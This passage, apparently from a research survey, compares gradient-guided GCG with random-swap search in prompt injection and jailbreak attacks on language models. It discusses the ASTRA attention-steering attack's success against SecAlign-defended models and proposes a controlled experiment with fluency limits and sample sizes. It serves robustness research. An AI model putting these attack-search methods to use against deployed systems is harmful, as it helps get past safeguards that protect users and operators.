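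*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) repeated the test on agents. On a Qwen model, GCG with random replacements performed as well as GCG with gradients, and sometimes better. The paper suggests that the loss in this task is too irregular for local information to help, and cites RAILS, a gradient-free jailbreak search that matched gradient-based ones.

*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) also changes only how GCG makes its shortlist. It replaces the gradient with a prediction of it that is faster to compute, so it doesn't test whether the search needs the gradient's guidance. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) does compare GCG with a baseline that uses no gradient, but that baseline draws a completely new random suffix at each attempt until one works. It never builds on an earlier attempt, so a gap between it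 and GCG would combine the value of the gradient with the value of keeping the best candidate. The experiment by Turbal and colleagues, in which random choice ruined the attack, suggests that keeping the best candidate matters a great deal.

| Study | What replaces the gradient's shortlist | Attack keeps the best candidate | Readable text required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandya and colleagues | Random swaps | Yes | No | No average difference |
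| *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* | Random swaps | Yes | No | Equal or better on a Qwen model |
| Turbal and colleagues | Proposals from a diffusion model | Yes | Yes | Much better, with other changes |

The first two rows are the best evidence on the gradient itself, and they suggest that its ranking helped little even when the attacker could use any gibberish. If this also holds for jailbreaks, the gradient has little benefit to lose when the text must be readable. However, both rows come from prompt injection, where the attacker wants the model to follow a different instruction, not to answer something it would refuse. GCG also fails almost completely against SecAlign, and two searches that both fail tend to have similar results.

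Access to a model's internals can be useful even if GCG's shortlist is weak. Pandya and colleagues later built ASTRA, an attack that uses gradients for a different objective, which is to find text that makes the model concentrate its attention on the injected instruction. It succeeded in 75% of cases against a Mistral model with SecAlign and 57% against a Llama-3 model, while GCG had almost no success against the same defence. An attacker with gradient access can choose objectives that can't be measured from log-probabilities, so testing GCG's shortlist can't set an upper limit on how useful that access is. ASTRA had no fluency objective, and it is unclear how much of its advantage would remain if the text also had to be fluent.

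### An experiment that would isolate the gradient

To measure how much gradients help when the text must be readable, a researcher would run one search in two versions that differ only in how they shortlist tokens. Both would first discard every token that breaks the fluency limit. One would then rank the remaining tokens by gradient, and the other would draw from them at random. The starting text, total computation, final selection and judge would be the same in both. Matching total computation is fairer than matching the number of steps, because each gradient takes about as much computation as three runs of the model.

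The researcher would then repeat the comparison at several fluency limits, from none to strict. If $S_{\text{grad}}(\tau)$ and $S_{\text{rand}}(\tau)$ are the two success rates at limit $\tau$, the value of the gradient at that limit is

$$G(\tau) = S_{\text{grad}}(\tau) - S_{\text{rand}}(\tau)$$

and the amount that readability removes is $G(\text{no limit}) - G(\tau)$. The counting argument predicts a large $G$ with no limit and a small one under a strict limit. Pandya and colleagues' result predicts a small $G$ throughout. Zhu and colleagues' argument would hold if $G$ stayed well above zero when the text had to be readable, especially at positions where many tokens were plausible.

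The limit should be on self-perplexity in a sliding window, since a bigram limit lets too much nonsense through. A third version, which takes its shortlist from a language model, would show whether proposals like those of Turbal and colleagues do better than a random draw from the plausible tokens. Running every version with and without a hand-written template would also show how much of PRS's lead over GCG comes from the template.

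The existing tests are too small for this. With 48 requests and success rates near 50%, the gap between two methods is uncertain by about 20 points either way. Detecting a 10-point gap reliably takes nearly 400 requests per version, and detecting a 10-point change in the gap takes about 800, although using the same requests in every version would reduce both numbers. Together, the 520 requests in AdvBench and the 300 from HarmBench that Boreiko and colleagues used would be about enough. The models should be unquantized, and some should be recent. Only the companies that built the leading closed chatbots could run the experiment on them, because nobody else can compute the gradients.
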